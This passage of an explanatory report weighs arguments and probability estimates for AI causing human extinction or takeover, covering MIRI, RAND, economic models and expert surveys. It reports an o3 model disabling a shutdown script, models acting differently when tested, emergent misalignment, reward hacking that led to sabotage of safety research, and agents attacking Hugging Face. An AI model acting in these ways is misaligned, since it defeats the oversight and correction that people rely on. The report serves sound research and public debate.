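The system would also have to manage without the people who run its power stations and replace its chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software restarted the work almost every time, but somebody still had to replace the broken parts. An AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working unless robots could do everything from repairing cables to manufacturing chips, and no robots can do that today. But robots may become common, and RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, warns that a software update might one day give hostile AI a physical presence through millions of them.

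An AI would need less independence from humans to take control than to cause human extinction, because it could use payment, deception or threats to get people to maintain its equipment for as long as it needed them.

The harm must also reach everywhere, or the survivors could rebuild. To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill even submarine crews and remote islanders. To take control permanently, it could leave people alive, but it would have to keep any of them from ever becoming strong enough to challenge it.

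### The argument for extinction

The best-known argument that superintelligence would do all this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a short version, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives a longer one. The argument has three main premises.

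1. Training does not fix a system's aims precisely, so a superintelligence built with present methods would very probably have aims that nobody chose.
2. More resources help with almost any aim, and so does avoiding shutdown. The system would therefore pursue both, at people's expense.
3. A system far more capable than people would win the resulting conflict.

If all three are true, everyone dies even though the system is not hostile to them. MIRI compares people in this situation to crabgrass on a construction site. The argument applies to systems built with anything like today's methods and understanding. MIRI thinks that safe methods probably exist in principle but that finding them could take several generations of researchers.

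### What training puts into a system

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar stand-ins for what their developers wanted, and expects these to do little harm until the systems become powerful enough to act on them freely.

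Jan Betley and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for this premise in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Although nobody had trained it to do so, the model then gave hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people.

In the same study, however, the hostile answers disappeared when the examples included a request for flawed code to use in a security class, although the code was the same. Developers can therefore study and change the surprising effects of training. A system's aims also don't have to be exactly right for people to survive, because a system that cared moderately about people would be much less dangerous than one that was indifferent to them.

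MIRI replies that a rough match is safe only while the system is weak. It compares the system to a tiger trained not to eat its keeper, which has learned to associate certain actions with the whip but does not share the keeper's wish to live. MIRI also argues that tests can't settle the matter, because a system with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does have a chance. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants reassurance from tests, and it also makes the premise hard to refute, since good behaviour by every model so far would be compatible with it.

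### Resources and the off switch

A chess program captures pieces because that helps it win, without hating its opponent. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would treat the physical world the same way. Being switched off or given a different goal would usually prevent it from achieving its current one, so it would treat both as obstacles, even without a survival instinct. MIRI also expects developers to make the problem worse by building systems that keep finding ways around obstacles, because long, difficult tasks require this ability.

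In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer by stating that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance vanished. They concluded that o3 had probably been unsure which instruction mattered more. That explanation is convincing for this experiment but fits the July agents less well, since many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.

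The chess comparison also has a weakness. Even the strongest chess program doesn't try to stop its owner from closing the laptop, because it evaluates only positions on the board. An AI agent has to model much more than that to be useful, but its developers can still train it to stay within certain limits, and customers have good reason to demand this.

### Amodei's objection to inevitability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers a more detailed version of the second premise, in which developers train an AI on a huge variety of tasks. Gaining power helps with most of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general and eventually seizes it from people.

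Amodei objects that this is a loose argument about incentives, which its supporters mistake for a proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat predictions about these systems turn out wrong. He thinks the argument assumes that an AI has a single narrow goal and pursues it consistently. But Anthropic's researchers have found that models seem to learn many humanlike characters from the text they first train on, and that later training mostly selects and adjusts one of these. Such a character might aim to finish its work, but also to be honest and to stop when asked. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling.

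He still thinks AI is dangerous, because training is unpredictable and he expects some of the strange behaviour it produces to be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a milder case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, and tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the developers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared, apparently because the model no longer treated cheating as a sign of its character.

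One reply to Amodei is MIRI's argument that if customers want agents that work for weeks without giving up, developers will favour characters that pursue an aim more consistently. Mixed motives don't guarantee safety either. Some of the July agents joined the attack to help their "peers", which is a very humanlike motive.

Amodei and MIRI also disagree about whether to wait for more evidence. Amodei thinks much stronger measures may eventually be necessary, but wants more evidence of imminent danger first. MIRI fears that the decisive evidence will arrive only when an AI is already strong enough to defeat humanity. Amodei is right that nobody has shown power-seeking to be inevitable, which weakens any claim of near-certain extinction. But there would still be a danger if only a few of many powerful systems turned out badly, and the outcome would depend on whether people and the other systems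 could stop them.

### Whether greater ability is enough to win

At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do almost 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. By the bottleneck formula for research, if a tenth of the work had to run at ordinary speed, the whole would go only about ten times faster. MIRI expects a superintelligence to reduce that share by planning each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It could also work with tiny machines or microbes, which take less time to build and test.

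Most of the evidence that AI can suddenly overtake people comes from games. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any person. But Go has fixed rules, nothing is hidden, and a computer can play millions of practice games against itself. Persuasion is more relevant, since an AI without robots would need human help. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. However, getting someone to give to charity is far easier than getting an engineer to hand over control of a power station.

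In one of MIRI's routes to extinction, people die as a side effect of machines that build more machines. These could multiply until their waste made Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months. The speed of growth matters a great deal, as a rough calculation for heat alone shows. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to a tenth of that sunlight would have roughly the effect of six doublings of carbon dioxide in the air. To produce it, energy use would have to grow 600-fold, or double a little more than nine times. That would take about nine months if energy use doubled every month, but 24 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year, the rate in the most extreme economic forecasts.

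When MIRI posted *The Problem* on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2025, one commenter objected that its overall view relied heavily on a very fast transition. The commenter thought it would be much harder to judge whether AI was likely to take over if people had three years to work with near-human systems before any was obviously superintelligent. People could use those years to test safeguards and use the weaker systems to develop better ones. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on these systems for such work because they may be misaligned themselves. It adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. However, a failed attempt could alert people to all the others, which weakens this last point.

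### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

MIRI considers it impossible to predict exactly how a superintelligence would act. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead examines particular methods by which AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They considered whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

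| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Pathogens | RAND could not rule out extinction | Isolated communities would survive unless AI took further action against them |
| Climate manipulation | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of very potent gases unnoticed |

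Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team at RAND thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000, the pathogen would have to infect everyone and kill 99.99995 per cent of them. The team thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected. But people would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

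The gases in the climate scenario trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Scientific American notes that the amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but this comparison understates the difficulty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop producing. The climate scenario requires more than ten thousand times that amount in total. An AI could hardly hide such a release, so it would have to keep people from acting on what they saw.

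RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's warning that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

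The RAND report concludes that none of its three routes would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone intended it, whereas MIRI thinks extinction could be a side effect. The two claims are compatible because RAND studied weapons and gases that people already know how to make, while MIRI's scenario requires machines that can reproduce themselves on an enormous scale. RAND's finding is therefore fairly reassuring about the next few years, but less so about a world in which robots run their own factories.

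The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, and would then have unlimited time to do as it liked with the rest. One reader defended RAND's deliberate choice to study only means of extinction, and asked for a concrete example of another method.

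The objection is right that control makes killing easier. The German occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from the Dutch civil service, which had stayed in place. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI would still need physical power, in the form of its own soldiers or robots, to make a surrender last. The example does show that a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone.

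### Why a superintelligence might keep people alive

An AI that wanted resources might still do better by leaving people alive to produce them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues this using models that economists use to study bandits and dictators. He assumes a misaligned superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own and which it can buy or steal.

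If people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI trades. In his next case, the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can then move some of their production to a rival's territory, so each AI limits what it takes from them to discourage this.

With a single dominant AI, people have nowhere to go. Thompson argues that it would still tax them if it was patient enough, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. It prefers taxation when

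δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gains in the first year by seizing everything, s is what it can seize in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, s is 2 and T is 20, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 80/98, or about 0.82. Thompson expects a machine with backups and no natural lifespan to be very patient.

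In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and otherwise it ignores them. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. He adds that building AI with only short-term aims, which some safety researchers propose to make it less likely to seek power, might make a powerful system more destructive.

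MIRI had already answered a related argument from comparative advantage, the principle that a stronger party can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. Thompson uses this principle to explain why the AI would want human labour, since its own computing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft than for mining zinc. MIRI replies that the principle fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other than by trading, and that an AI could build more machines to do any work it wanted done. People did not keep trading with horses after they had cars. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

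This objection changes the value of s in Thompson's formula. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI uses people's land and energy for its own machines and gets 50 a year. It then gains more by replacing people than by taxing them, getting 100 rather than 20 in the first year and 50 rather than 20 in every later year. The AI's patience no longer protects people, because a patient AI gains most from replacing them.

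Thompson's case is therefore strongest while machines are scarce and depend on human industry, and it weakens as they become able to do everything more cheaply than humans. But the earlier period is also dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, people might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Thompson's models leave out this danger because the AI in them never has to fear for its survival.

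Even if Thompson is right, people might lose control of their future. He accepts that his dominant AI could enslave people, and expects it to treat them well enough to keep them productive. Humanity would avoid extinction, but permanent enslavement would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Routes without a sudden takeover

A person could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, and would need neither a misaligned system nor robots. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. The evidence on how much AI helps with biological work is mixed. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised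 trial in which only about 5 per cent of novices with AI help completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. Lack of laboratory skill apparently still limited novices, though stronger models may have changed that since. A human attacker would also face RAND's problem of isolated survivors, so such misuse is more likely to kill a great many people than to cause extinction.

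People could also lose control gradually, without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve people. Each step can look sensible, since a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. The main objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use them to stop the process once they noticed it. Experience with oil suggests that this is possible but not assured. Many governments that depend on oil revenue need little from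 their citizens and largely ignore them, whereas Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them.

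## How the probabilities are estimated

No AI takeover has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Every published probability is therefore somebody's degree of belief. Researchers gather these beliefs by surveying large numbers of experts, by having smaller panels forecast and argue over weeks or months, or by breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Surveys can measure what a profession thinks but not whether it is right. Organizers can reward panelists for accuracy, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to check. Breaking a scenario into steps shows which step a person's estimate depends on, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the list of steps is incomplete.

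Waiting does little to show which estimate is better, either. Suppose one person gives extinction in the next ten years a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. Humanity's survival would be only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99 against 0.90), so observing it would be only weak evidence for the first.

### Surveys of experts

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the average answers.

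| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
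| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The last row puts good outcomes at 52 per cent and bad ones at 31 per cent. But about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and these people thought catastrophe much more likely than the two technical groups did. Weighting each group equally would lower the figure for catastrophe from 18 to 14 per cent.

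The research group AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, about 15 per cent of those invited. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

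Other respondents were asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This is inconsistent with the lower median for the broader question, since losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a vivid cause apparently makes an outcome seem more likely.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave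 them at least a 25 per cent chance.

A small shift in opinion was enough to double the median from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, had already given at least 10 per cent.

The survey had a large sample, but its low response rate leaves room for error. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10 per cent, the share giving 10 per cent or more would be about 5 per cent of those invited, not 51 per cent. Nothing suggests that non-respondents' answers would be so one-sided, but the survey can't rule it out. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

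Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before a talk on the subject, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers. A researcher can also take a risk seriously without ranking it first. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

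*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among people. But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included news of the human surveys, so their agreement provides little more evidence of accuracy than one model's answer would.

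### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more considered answers in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about near-term political and economic events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, FRI rewarded persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

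| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Under the second row's definition, the RAND example would count as extinction even though 4,000 people survive. News reports often omit one of the columns. For instance, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI as near 3 per cent. That is the experts' estimate, which is eight times the superforecasters'.

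Months of debate had hardly narrowed the disagreement between people who were worried about AI and sceptics, so in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find out why. It had 11 people from each group spend an average of 31 hours each on the disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

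The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought powerful AI was about 90 per cent likely by 2100. The worried group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected AI to change the world gradually, with time for people to respond, while the worried group thought a decisive change could come within decades.

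Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even that would have closed only a small part of the gap, so Zhou and Freeman's work on self-replication, which addresses part of the question, is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

In its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI questions the same people repeatedly and checks their answers as events allow. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, reports that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would independently develop new cancer cures and outdo any software engineer. A commenter objected that panel members had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in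 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid. The objection is sound, so the 23 per cent is at best a rough stand-in for a probability.

In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century. To count as AGI, AI had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article treats the panel as the best available attempt at such forecasts and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, though the chance that it will is disturbingly high.

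Panels are as sensitive to wording as surveys are. In 2023 FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events to compare. Few people have a stable opinion about very small probabilities, and a percentage scale encourages them to pick a whole number.

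The estimates depend just as much on how the event is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage Amodei expects from a botnet. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely (1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85). The risks overlap, which lowers that number, but few of the experts can have had a figure anywhere near 85 per cent in mind.

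### How earlier forecasts about AI fared

Some dated predictions about AI are now old enough to check, and they have been wrong in both directions, some too early and others too late. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a person could do within 20 years. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 computer scientists from the early 1970s in which 17 per cent chose 20 years as the time until AI reached adult human level. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

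More systematic forecasts from recent years have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, and the best model reached 50 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models achieved it in July 2025.

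A common way to score a forecast that gave probability p to an event that happened is (1 − p)², and lower is better. The superforecasters would get 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. One question is too few to judge forecasters by, but the tournament's participants also underestimated AI on several other tests.

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have also kept moving their dates closer. In the 2016 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey, the year was 2042. A well-informed group should not keep revising its forecast in the same direction, because it could anticipate the revision. Yet when respondents to the latest survey were asked about the automation of every occupation, a question that sounds almost the same, their answer was 2098.

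Forecasters seem to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how quickly AI will replace people at work. A catastrophe would require AI to act successfully in the world, so it isn't clear which error is the better guide to the risk. FRI found no link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The superforecasters' mistakes about mathematics are a good reason to distrust their timelines, but only a weak reason to replace their risk estimate of 0.38 per cent with the experts' 3 per cent.

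### Breaking a scenario into steps

The best-known estimate that splits the risk into separate premises is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. It concerns AI that can plan, understands its own situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. The paper gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

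| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
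| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith raised his total to over 10 per cent in 2022. Reviewers who worked through the premises reached totals ranging from 0.00002 per cent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, by MIRI's Nate Soares. The method did little to produce agreement, but it made it easier to see which premises they disagreed about. For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but thinks safe systems will be nearly as easy to build as dangerous ones can lower the probability of the third premise to 10 per cent, which reduces the total to just over 1 per cent.

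The multiplication has traps of its own. Take a simplified route to catastrophe with five steps, each 60 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078, or about 8 per cent

If the author has missed a sixth step that is also 60 per cent likely, the true figure is under 5 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies a step of this kind, from the collapse of civilisation to the death of the last survivors.

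Missing a route has the opposite effect. If there are three independent routes, each with an 8 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.078)³ = 0.216, or about 22 per cent

Carlsmith estimates the risk only from misaligned AI systems that seek power. Misuse by people and a gradual loss of human influence are separate routes to catastrophe, so his figure would not cover all existential risk from AI even if every premise were right. Including those routes would raise the total, but by less than if the routes were independent, because they tend to share steps, and most of them require very capable AI.

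Steps that look separate may have a common cause, which can make it much more likely that they all happen. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of five steps is 90 per cent likely, and otherwise each is 30 per cent likely. Each step then has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2, or about 30 per cent. That is almost four times the 8 per cent found by treating the steps as independent and calculating 0.6⁵. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for this in principle. In practice, people find it hard to imagine that four alarming things have already happened and then raise their estimate of the fifth enough.

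Soares made a similar criticism, and a well-known election forecast illustrates it. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the calculation was flawed because it kept the odds at 50 per cent for every stage. A candidate who survives the first three stages is stronger than he looked at the start and should get better odds at the fourth.

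### Why individual estimates cannot be averaged

Newspapers often quote one prominent person's estimate. Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře* covers the estimate Hinton gave on BBC radio in 2024, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a later interview in which he gave a different one. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave his estimate on X after a colleague resigned in protest.

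Paul Christiano has given several probability estimates. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, runs the Alignment Research Center and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites the figures he gave that month. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) presents his November lectures in his own words. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary, includes an estimate from the podcast.

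| Person and date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | None stated | 10–20% |
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | None stated | 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | None stated | 4%; 15% |
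| Christiano, November 2026 lecture | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, November 2026 podcast | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government exists | 1 year | No slowdown | 1 in 3 |

The estimates differ most in the events they cover. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but everyone might survive, so his 50–50 estimate is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction. His one-in-three estimate is for AI having a certain capability, and a system with that capability might never try to overthrow anyone.

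Similar percentages can hide a disagreement when they cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years would be about 3 to 7 per cent over ten. Hubinger's figure is higher, although headlines use "10 per cent" for both. Hinton has since moved closer to Hubinger. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Hinton does not find 10 per cent within a decade unreasonable, while Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term route to extinction. Christiano's September numbers imply that the annual risk is rising, because a constant 4 per cent a year would give 11.5 per cent over three years rather than the 15 per cent he gives.

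A risk estimate can change greatly under different conditions. Christiano hopes the risk is much lower than 50 per cent because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path. Calculating the overall risk would require the chance that they do take it and the risk if they don't. He gave neither number, but if they were 30 and 10 per cent, and the risk on the fastest path were 50 per cent, the total would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. He said in the lecture that he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, and that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion.

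Averaging these rows would not give the probability of any particular event. It would also count the same evidence several times, because the speakers know one another's arguments and have all seen the same incidents.

### Benefit forecasts and the forecasters' interests

Researchers have done much less to estimate the probability of large benefits. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a probability for "extremely good" outcomes, and LEAP includes questions about medicine and growth. But no well-known study has broken the end of disease into steps, given each a probability and invited critics to substitute their own numbers, as Carlsmith did for takeover. Amodei's November prediction for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness is also a conjunction, since all four would have to disappear. If each had a generous 60 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all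 four would be 13 per cent. A shared cause such as powerful AI would raise that figure, just as it raises the chance of catastrophe.

Benefit forecasts are also easier to check, because they specify diseases and dates within a working career. Gizmodo quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The year 2027 is about to begin, and anyone can check the prediction when it ends.

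Companies have an obvious commercial interest in promising benefits, since they make these promises to investors and customers. Warnings can also serve the interests of those who make them, though less directly. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can be easier for a rich company to meet than for a small rival. Gizmodo, as cited by Infobae, remarked that urgency helps safety organisations raise money, but thought it cynical to see nothing more in the warnings. AI Impacts itself has relied on donors who worry about AI.

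Those who dismiss the risk may profit as well. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, would lose a great deal from a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called a 10 per cent figure from Hinton "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He is right that no measurement supports the figure, but none supports an estimate near zero either.

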